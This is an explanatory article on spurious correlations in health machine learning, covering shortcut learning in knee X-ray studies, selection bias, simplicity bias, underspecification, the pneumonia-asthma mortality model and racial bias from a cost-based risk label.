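# Spurious correlations found by machine learning in health data: separating real associations from artefacts and ethically unacceptable factors

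## Useful signals, artefacts and stand-ins for race or sex

Machine learning methods build predictive models from examples instead of hand-written rules. In health care, a developer collects patients' records, scans or clinical notes (the *training data*) together with a recorded outcome for each patient (the *label*). An algorithm then adjusts the model until its output is close to the labels. Each piece of information that goes into the model is a *predictor*. For a model of stroke risk, the training data might be ten years of clinic records, the label might be whether each patient had a stroke, and blood pressure might be one of the predictors.

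A learning algorithm finds predictors that correlate with the label without determining why they do. High blood pressure correlates with stroke because it damages arteries. The admitting ward's code may correlate with stroke just as closely, because stroke patients are sent to the stroke ward. Both improve the model's fit, but only blood pressure helps predict stroke in a patient who has not been admitted yet. Other correlations are reliable but depend on race, sex or poverty, and a hospital that acts on them may treat people unfairly. Judging a correlation therefore requires knowing whether it will hold where clinicians use the model and whether acting on it is fair to patients.

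### Two studies of the same knee X-rays

The Osteoarthritis Initiative is an American study of knee osteoarthritis, the slow breakdown of the joint. It enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, 58% of them women, according to *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, the project page of NIAMS, the US government's arthritis institute. Five clinical sites X-rayed the participants' knees over several years, and researchers anywhere can download the images. Two teams that downloaded them got very different results.

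Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, and the gap hardly shrinks when researchers compare only people whose X-rays look equally bad. This usually means that their X-rays have the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a score from 0 to 4 that radiologists assign using a system based on decades-old work on white British populations. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grade doesn't capture something inside it. To find out which, Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network, a very flexible kind of model, using the patient's own pain score as the main label. The score runs from 0 to 100, and lower means more pain. They trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients set aside beforehand.

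| Gap in pain score (points) | No adjustment | Adjusting for the radiologists' grade | Adjusting for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

Pierson's team tested whether the network was simply detecting race from the image and predicting pain from that. In a regression on pain, the weight of the network's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.83 when they held race, income and education fixed, and to 0.77 when they instead held fixed the site, the visit, age, sex, body mass index and several other factors. They also trained the network on four sites and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each site in turn. On average, its score still accounted for 31% of the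 racial gap in pain, against 7% for the grade. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those with worse scores had higher odds of severe pain later. The network's advantage over the grade roughly halved when the team left all Black patients out of the training data.

The team could not determine which features of the knee carried the signal. The score was also a weak guide to any one person's pain, explaining 16% of the variation compared with 10% for the grade. Even so, the team's speculative estimate was that using the score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%.

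Hill and colleagues gave a cautionary example in December 2024. They trained networks of the same design, ResNet-18, on more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 participants from the same collection, in the same standing view. Instead of pain, the networks had to predict whether a participant had reported avoiding beer or avoiding refried beans. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports that they reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The *AUC* is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

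Eating beans does not visibly change a knee, and Hill's team also ruled out chance. They attributed the predictions to *shortcuts*. A shortcut is a feature unrelated to the disease (here, to the diet) that a model uses because it predicts the label in the training data. ZME Science reported that networks could predict a participant's sex from the images with a score of 98.7%, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. The outlet calls these figures accuracies, but it also uses that name for the AUCs for beer and beans, so they may be AUCs too. Networks could also predict the year of the X-ray. If men drink more beer than women, or people in one city drink more than people in another, then an image that reveals sex or city also gives some information about beer drinking.

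That route is plausible, but Hill's team did not claim to have proved it. In a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, they cautioned that a network that can learn to recognise a variable does not necessarily use it when trained for another task. The team tried removing differences between sites or between X-ray manufacturers, but the networks found other patterns. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*, published by the team's own hospital system, Dartmouth Health, describes the attempts as "only marginally successful".

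The same images and the same kind of network produced one result that may help patients and one that is nonsense, and a respectable AUC is not enough to tell them apart. The first result is more credible because knee damage is known to lead to pain, and because Pierson's team examined the rival explanations one at a time.

The weakest check in Pierson's study is the one across sites. *External validation* means testing a model on data from a hospital or population not used to build it. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies that predict worsening of the disease, 32 of which trained their models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. It does not count a held-out site from that project as independent, because the project's sites share imaging protocols and quality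 control. The median AUC was 0.75 in tests on outside data, against 0.81 in tests on data from the same source as the training data. Pierson's study is therefore good evidence that knees hold signs of pain that the standard grade misses, but much weaker evidence that this network would find them in an ordinary clinic.

An AUC also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. Halving every patient's predicted risk would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of severe knee pain, about 20 of them should turn out to have it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats ranking, calibration and usefulness separately, and notes that developers report calibration less often than ranking.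 One measure of usefulness is *net benefit*, the health gained from acting on the predictions minus the harm from needless action. For a knee model, that would mean weighing the operations that relieve pain against those that don't help.

### Three kinds of correlation

A clinically meaningful correlation reflects the patient's health. The correlation between a narrowed joint space and pain is an example, and much of what Pierson's network detected is probably clinically meaningful too.

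An *artefact* is a pattern that comes from how people collected, coded or selected the data. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a well-known case from 2018, in which a network for detecting pneumonia relied on a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray. The token's position predicted the disease because technicians at different hospitals put it in slightly different spots and the hospitals had different rates of pneumonia. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on software for detecting shortcuts, mentions a more extreme case, a dataset in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture perfectly.

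The remaining kind works through a *proxy*, a variable that carries information about another variable that is absent or that the analyst may not use. A patient's postcode, for example, carries information about income. The proxies that cause the most trouble stand in for a *protected characteristic*, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability. Discrimination law restricts treating people differently on the basis of these traits, for example by offering surgery to men but only painkillers to equally ill women. Leaving the trait out of a model's inputs may not remove the information about it. Analysts call a risk model *race-aware* if it takes the patient's recorded race as an input and *race-unaware* if it does not. All the knee networks were race-unaware, but the X-rays they worked from contained enough information to identify race most of the time.

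A single variable can belong to all three kinds. One example is the place where a patient had a chest X-ray. It is a useful signal because patients in intensive care are sicker than outpatients. It is also a source of artefacts. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on synthetic chest X-rays, lists differences between institutions and between care settings among the established causes of shortcuts. A model can recognise the setting from the markers on the film, which change whenever a department buys new ones. Where hospitals serve neighbourhoods of different racial make-up, the place is also a stand-in for race. Whether it belongs in a model depends on the model's purpose. A hospital planning its staffing can reasonably use it. A program meant to find pneumonia in the lungs should not rely on it, because a patient with clear lungs would get a worse result just for being in intensive care.

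Much the same is true of any *care-process variable*, which records what clinicians did rather than the state of the patient's body. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, and neural networks have used the drain to detect the collapse. The link is real, but it only finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

Two mechanisms produce many of the misleading correlations. One is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the predictor and the outcome and so makes them correlate. Body weight changes how a knee looks on an X-ray and also makes knees hurt, so a network could predict pain from signs of weight alone. Pierson's team therefore split their patients by body mass index, and the network's score predicted pain better than the grade did in every group.

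*Selection bias* is a distortion that arises when entry into a dataset depends on the things being studied. The Osteoarthritis Initiative is an example. According to *Anterior knee pain as a potential risk factor for falls*, people who did not yet have symptomatic osteoarthritis could join only if they had a risk factor for it, such as excess weight, an old knee injury, a family history or an age over 70. A slim volunteer therefore needed a different risk factor, such as an injury. Among these volunteers, being overweight will tend to go with fewer injuries, even if the two are unrelated in the general population. A model fitted to the volunteers will include that pattern and apply it in clinics where it is false.

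### What "spurious" means

Some people call a correlation "spurious" when it is due to chance. If researchers test a thousand blood markers in fifty patients, a few will correlate with survival by chance, and those correlations will disappear as more patients are added. The beer result is not spurious in this sense.

In statistics, "spurious" has a wider meaning and covers any correlation that is not causal. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, gives this as the standard meaning, with the relationship either coincidental or confounded by an outside variable. By this definition, nicotine-stained fingers are a spurious predictor of lung cancer, because smoking causes both, but a doctor estimating someone's risk should still consider them. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the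 night. Neither causes the other, but the brightness would predict the tide fairly well.

Few machine learning papers define spurious correlations causally. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 and found only 12 that did. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to carry over to new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), harmful (80) or not what a human would use (53), and many papers gave more than one. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable population, so saying that one does not generalise means little unless the paper specifies the population.

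For deciding whether to use a model on patients, a practical definition of a *spurious correlation* is an association in the data that will not hold, or will mislead, when clinicians use the model for its purpose on their patients. Under this definition, stained fingers can be a useful signal for estimating cancer risk. Causation still matters if someone wants to change the predictor, because scrubbing the fingers would not prevent cancer. The definition also covers correlations that are stable but unsuitable for the model's purpose. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, Black patients reported more pain than other patients but had about 0.78 times their odds of getting knee surgery. A model trained to predict surgery could reproduce that pattern accurately across many hospitals, but it would consistently mislead clinicians who used it to judge who needs surgery.

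This definition also determines the order of work. It helps to know first why flexible models find so many correlations, because that tells an analyst how suspicious to be. The next step is to establish the purpose of the prediction and what the label measures, since without those nobody can say what would count as misleading. Only then is it worth testing individual predictors, with different methods for patient records and images, and checking whether the model uses a protected characteristic. If it does, someone has to decide whether the characteristic may stay, first on medical and ethical grounds and then under the law. Removal comes last and is followed by new tests, because Hill's networks began using new shortcuts as soon as the team removed the old ones.

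## Why flexible models find so many correlations

A hospital dataset contains far more correlations than disease alone would produce. Some arise by chance, others because age, poverty and habits affect almost everything in a medical record, and others because only certain people end up in the records. Training determines which of these correlations a model uses. More data of the same kind can remove the chance correlations but not the others.

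### Chance, when there are many variables

Suppose a laboratory measures 10,000 blood markers in 100 patients, and none of the markers is related to how long the patients live. Each marker's true correlation with survival time is zero, but the correlation measured in these patients will differ slightly from zero by chance. The typical size of this difference, called the *standard error*, is about 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. Here it is 0.1, so a marker chosen in advance will show a correlation stronger than 0.2 only about one time in twenty.

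Researchers don't usually report a marker chosen in advance, however. They report the best one. The chance that a useless marker lands more than t standard errors from zero shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among p markers, the luckiest gets to about the point where p × e^(−t²/2) equals 1. Solving for t gives √(2 ln p), where ln is the natural logarithm, and multiplying by the standard error gives the formula:

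largest correlation from pure noise ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

For p = 10,000 and n = 100, this is √(18.4 / 100), or about 0.43, which would look like a strong finding in a medical journal. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a sharper version that subtracts ln(ln p) from 2 ln p, lowering the figure to 0.40. Both versions are approximations for markers that are unrelated to one another, and they become inaccurate when there are very few patients. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that the largest noise correlation can get close to 1 if n stays fixed while the number of variables keeps growing.

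In the formula, p is the number of associations the search could have found. This may far exceed the number of columns in the spreadsheet, because a flexible model can also use products of variables, cut-off points and combinations that nobody specified. For example, 10,000 markers form about 50 million pairs, and using that number for p raises the result from 0.43 to 0.60. The true figure would be somewhat different because the pairs overlap.

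The analyst's choices also multiply the number of attempts. Ten definitions of the outcome, ten subgroups and ten ways of filling in missing values make 1,000 analyses per marker. By the same rough formula, the resulting 10 million attempts could produce a correlation of up to about 0.57 from noise. AI agents that write and run their own analysis code can work through all of these analyses unattended, so a result means little without a count of the attempts. Statistical methods for controlling false discoveries, which a later section applies to patient records, need that count.

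Chance correlations become even stronger when a model combines several variables. Fan and colleagues showed this with gene data from 90 people, half Japanese and half Han Chinese. They tried to predict the activity of CHRNA6, a gene studied in nicotine addiction research, from 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. LASSO, a standard method that keeps a few predictors and discards the rest, kept 25. The refitted model's output had a correlation of 0.92 with the gene's real activity. The team then estimated how well the best set of 25 predictors would fit an outcome that was pure noise, and repeated the comparison for smaller models.

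| Measurements in the model | Correlation with the real gene | Level that pure noise exceeds one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 23 | 0.91 | 0.997 |

Only the models with two or three measurements beat the noise. Larger models fit the real gene better, but adding measurements improved the fit to noise even more. A model that fails this strict test may still contain a real association. When the team simulated 100 patients and 400 variables, four of which truly affected the outcome, the fitted model failed to beat noise in 40% to 70% of runs.

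### Large samples, where nearly everything correlates

With a million patients, the standard error is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.003 is three standard errors from zero. A correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance only about once in 370 tries. This nearly rules out chance for a predictor chosen in advance, but not for the best of 10,000 predictors, because the formula above gives 0.0043 as the largest correlation expected by chance. The correlation is also tiny, since the predictor accounts for only nine millionths (0.003 squared) of the variation in the outcome.

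Confounding easily explains such a correlation. If a single outside factor is the only link between a predictor and an outcome, their correlation is the product of the factor's correlations with each of them. A factor that correlates at only 0.055 with both produces a correlation of 0.003. One that correlates at 0.2 with both produces 0.04, which is forty standard errors from zero in a million patients. Age could easily produce a correlation that large between many pairs of entries in a medical record.

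The American psychologist Paul Meehl argued that in the study of people nearly everything correlates with everything else to some degree, and called this the "crud factor". In a 1990 paper, he described how he and David Lykken had analysed questionnaires from 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They compared 15 items, on topics such as family, religion and leisure, two at a time, and found a statistically significant association in all 105 pairs. Meehl thought these associations were real but had tangled causes, so finding one gave very little support to any particular theory. Likewise, statistical significance in a large set of hospital records mostly shows that the set is large.

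A large dataset can also be badly wrong about the population it came from. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, asks whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or a self-reported dataset that covers 80% of the population. The answer depends on an identity for the error in an average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the dataset and σ is the standard deviation of the measured variable. The important term is ρ, the correlation across the whole population between being in the dataset and the value of that variable. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose whether to take part.

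Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to tell pollsters their choice. The correlation ρ was only about 0.005 in size. With answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people would typically have about the same error. Yet the usual formula would give the 2.3 million answers a standard error of about 0.03 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

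The paradox also appears in health data. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of how many Indian adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose in mid-2021, using the country's vaccination portal as the benchmark. The survey with a median sample of 25,000 was off by 37% on average, while the one with a median sample of 2,700 was off by 14%. Meng's identity concerns averages, and correlations are calculated from averages, so they can have the same problem.

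### Selection: how admission links unrelated conditions

Hospital records are what *Slow data public health* calls "organic" data, a by-product of another activity, in this case providing care. People usually appear in them because they are ill, and this selection alone can create a correlation.

In an imaginary town of 10,000 people, 10% have gallstones, 10% have asthma, and the two conditions are unrelated. In one year, the hospital admits half of the people with only one condition, three quarters of those with both, and 5% of those with neither.

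| | In the town | Share admitted | In hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Gallstones only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Asthma only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 5% | 405 |

In the town, 10% of people have asthma whether or not they have gallstones. In the hospital, 75 of the 525 patients with gallstones have asthma (14%), compared with 450 of the 855 without gallstones (53%). The correlation between the two conditions is zero in the town and −0.38 in the hospital. This happens for the same reason as with the slim volunteers in the knee study. Patients without gallstones needed another reason to be admitted, and it was often asthma.

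The direction of the distortion depends on the admission rates. Selection into hospital multiplies the true odds ratio (the odds of asthma with gallstones divided by the odds without) by a factor equal to the rate for people with both conditions times the rate for people with neither, divided by the product of the other two rates. Here that factor is 0.75 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15. If the rates were 80%, 20%, 20% and 5%, the factor would be 1 and the hospital data would show no false link. If the rate for people with both conditions were higher than 80% and the other rates stayed the same, the conditions would appear to go together.

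The correlation does not depend on the size of the town. A town of 10 million would give the same percentages and the same correlation of −0.38, but with much narrower error bars.

### Easy features first

All these correlations are in the data before training starts, but a model does not use them equally. Developers usually train neural networks by *gradient descent*. The network starts with random weights. The algorithm measures the error on some of the training examples, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

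A neural network quickly learns a feature that separates sick from healthy patients with a single cut-off, because the data from nearly every patient push its weights in the same direction. A feature that is dangerous at both extremes, such as blood potassium, takes longer to learn because different patients' data push the weights in different directions. Before the network learns the harder feature, it may already classify most patients correctly using the easy one, which leaves little error to drive further learning. This tendency to learn simple rules is called *simplicity bias*.

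Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong this bias can be. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary between the two classes needed fewer straight pieces. In one experiment, they paired a handwritten zero with a car and a handwritten one with a truck, so that either half of the image was enough to identify the class. Several standard networks trained on 50,000 of these images relied on the digit alone. Shuffling the vehicles between images had no effect on the results, while shuffling the digits made the networks do no better than chance. A network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

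The bias towards simple features persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. Shah's team gave networks one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and many complex features that were each right every time. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When the team removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex features from the same number of examples and scored 100%.

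Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious features are so harmful because they are often simple. This hypothesis fits the metal token on a chest X-ray, which has a sharp outline and looks much the same in every image, unlike the faint haze of early pneumonia. But Shah and colleagues used artificial datasets, and real shortcuts rarely work for every patient. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that when simple features predict the label only for certain subgroups, complex features keep some of their predictive power. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs may well use the chest drain when there is one and the lung itself otherwise. Its average score would then hide weaker performance on patients whom doctors have not yet treated.

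### Equal scores from different features

Networks trained on the same data in the same way often use different features, although simplicity bias might suggest they would all use the same ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it produces then depends on arbitrary details such as the *random seed*, the number that determines the network's starting weights.

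A simple epidemic model shows how this happens. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If the data show growth of 0.2 a day, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits perfectly, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Early case counts alone cannot distinguish these pairs, however accurate the counts are. But in the standard model that D'Amour's team used, the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak below 5%.

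The team found the same thing in a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 versions on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, changing only the random seed and the type of network unit. On ordinary test data the versions performed almost equally well, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point scale of precision and recall. The team then altered the test records by shifting the time of day of every entry and removing blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. These changes disturb the traces of hospital routine in the records without changing the condition of the patients' kidneys. Routine tests happen in the morning, for instance, while patients who need closer watching also have blood taken at other times.

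Performance fell and varied more between versions. Of two versions that differed only in their random seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes than the other. Most of the decisions that flipped in one version were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other. A hospital choosing between the two on test scores could not have seen these differences.

D'Amour and colleagues report three other medical cases:

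- *Eye scans.* Ten versions of a network for diabetic eye disease differed more in AUC on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types and clearly different calibration on the new one.
- *Skin photographs.* Ten versions of a network for skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For one of the darker types, the variation was larger than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). The team calls this result exploratory.
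- *Genetic risk scores.* Neighbouring genetic variants are often near-duplicates, so an analyst can swap one for another at almost no cost. The team built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye in this way. All did about equally well on British participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study, but they varied widely on participants whom the team classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

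Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves accuracy on the dataset. Surgeons often draw in ink around moles that they suspect are cancerous. If the ink carries information that the rest of the photograph lacks, the most accurate models on that dataset have to use it. In the underspecified case, an equally accurate model without the shortcut may exist, but nothing in the training procedure selects it. Dropping the shortcut may then not reduce accuracy. D'Amour's team trained a version of the kidney model without time stamps, and it scored just as well on the ordinary test data, although they describe that result as preliminary.

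### Does more data cure the problem?

More data helps most when spurious correlations arise by chance. *Challenges in translational machine learning* (Couckuyt, Seurinck and colleagues, 2022) points out that models trained on small samples overfit, so they fit accidents of the training data and do badly on new patients. It recommends pooling data across institutions, which also brings in a wider variety of patients. By the noise formula, it takes about 18.4 / 0.05², or roughly 7,400, patients to push the largest correlation among 10,000 useless markers below 0.05. Large hospital systems have that many patients, but studies of rare diseases do not.

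Pooling data from several hospitals can create new spurious correlations. Van Hartskamp, Consoli and colleagues (2019) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Health Care Applications* that recruiting more patients also adds uncontrolled variation, since no two hospitals treat patients in exactly the same way. Some of that variation gives models a new shortcut. Suppose 30% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and 10% of those from another, and each hospital has its own scanner. Within either hospital, the scanner can't be correlated with pneumonia because every image comes from the same one. If equal numbers of images from both hospitals are pooled, the scanner has a correlation of 0.25 with the disease.

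More data can even move a network from a good feature to a bad one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length has two parts:

total length = bits to describe the rule + N × bits needed per label once the rule is known

N is the number of training examples. A complicated rule costs more at the start but may save something on every example, so it wins once N exceeds the extra cost divided by the saving. If recognising diseased lung tissue takes 20,000 more bits than recognising a metal token, and saves 0.1 bits per patient, the switch comes at 200,000 patients. If the token is nearly as good as the tissue and the saving is only 0.01 bits, it comes at 2 million. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

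With enough examples, a model may switch a second time, to an even more complicated rule that works out where each image came from and uses whatever predicts the label there. Such a rule does better on familiar sources but may fail at a new one. Marty and colleagues tested both switches with images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue, while a set of small watermarks was highly predictive but had to be memorised. In one set-up, more data moved the networks from colour to the shape of the digit. In the other, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, then fell as the networks began to use the watermarks instead. Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

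That is good evidence for the mechanism in a simple setting where the features are separate. The authors acknowledge that real tasks mix many partly useful features. Nobody can yet calculate where the two switching points lie for a collection of chest X-rays, so nobody can tell from the size of a medical dataset which kind of feature a model trained on it will use.

More records of the same kind do little to solve confounding, selection or underspecification. The kidney models used data from over 700,000 patients and still differed in how heavily they relied on hospital routine. An ordinary test set doesn't expose the problem either, because randomly splitting one dataset into training and test parts leaves the same biases in both. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists this among the causes of shortcut learning. The records that help are ones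 in which the shortcut and the disease don't occur together, such as X-rays of pneumonia patients from hospitals where the disease is rare. A few thousand well-chosen patients of that kind can help more than another million from the same wards. In the framework of Marty and colleagues, more varied sources make the shortcut less predictive, so a network needs fewer examples to stop relying on it.

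## State what the prediction is for and what the label measures

A correlation that holds in more patients, at more hospitals and on new test data can still be unsafe to act on. Whether it is safe depends on how someone will use the prediction and what the label measures.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers on the Cost-Effective Health Care project at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Patients with mild pneumonia would be more comfortable there, and their treatment would be much cheaper. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) put the cost of a hospital case at $7,517 in 1994 and that of a home case at no more than $421. The researchers planned to predict each patient's chance of dying, admit the patients at high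 risk and send the others home.

The main dataset covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. It held 46 predictors, including age, temperature, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models trained on 9,847 of the patients and tested on the other 4,352. They included a neural network, a program that generated if-then rules, and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates differed by no more than one percentage point.

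The rules were less accurate than the network, but people could read them. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tuned the rule program to avoid labelling patients who died as low risk. When they counted that error as 30 times worse than labelling a survivor as high risk, the rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients low risk, and 15 of them died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%.

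*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rule was alarming because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural network, said in a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the team's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and get to a doctor sooner, and hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some straight to intensive care. Fewer of them died because the treatment worked so well.

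This explanation is the doctors' judgement. None of the 46 predictors records intensive care, so no model trained on them could separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the care. Some invented numbers show why that matters:

| Pneumonia patients | Die with the usual care | Would die if sent home | Deaths that hospital care prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 6% | 20% | 14 per 100 |
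| Without asthma | 11% | 14% | 3 per 100 |

A model trained on hospital records learns to predict the first column and may do so exactly. An insurer needs that column to estimate how many patients will survive, and so how much money to set aside for their care. Caruana gives this as an example of a use for which the asthma pattern is correct. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs the other two columns, which show that patients with asthma should be the last to go.

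The project's researchers knew that their data had this weakness in general. Ambrosino's team wrote that a model trained only on inpatients had learned to predict "low risk for inpatient mortality". In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated that applying such predictions to home care required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That may well be true for most mild cases. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients. In that trial, giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients, although an average over all patients can hide harm to a small group.

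Adding patients treated at home did not remove the assumption either. For the 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues used a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some of whom were treated at home. If doctors had followed the best neural network, they would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients. Five of those 394 (1.3%) died or became severely ill, compared with five of the 280 patients (1.8%) whom doctors actually treated at home. However, 132 of the 394 had received hospital care, and nobody knows how they would have done without it.

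On this second dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Some of that gap may come from how the regression's variables were chosen, because the regression scored 0.83 when trained on half as many patients. The team still decided against using the network on patients and went ahead only with models that people could read. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change it. The team could have dealt with asthma in the network as well, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

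They were probably right to worry. Two decades later, Caruana's team fitted a new model to data from the original 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate, readable curve for each predictor, plus a few for pairs of predictors. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The team suspects that earlier and more aggressive care is again the reason, but has not confirmed it. A later section covers how such curves can be edited by hand.

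### Cost as a stand-in for need

The pneumonia models had a sensible label, death, that treatment had altered. Other labels measure the wrong thing from the start.

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores one widely used product gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores for its programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

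The software used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. Judged against that label, it was fair, because Black and white patients with similar scores had similar costs. Among patients with the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

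Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, poorer kidney function and more severe anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This is because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, their care cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer's team points to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

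To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
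| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, though that group accounted for somewhat less of the total spending. This is a small loss for programmes meant to manage illness, especially as they mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall.

News reports and summaries often quote a larger increase from the same study, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase comes from a simulation in which the team replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It measures the disparity in the original scores, and no retrained model achieved it.

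The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health and cost, with the rest of the model unchanged, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

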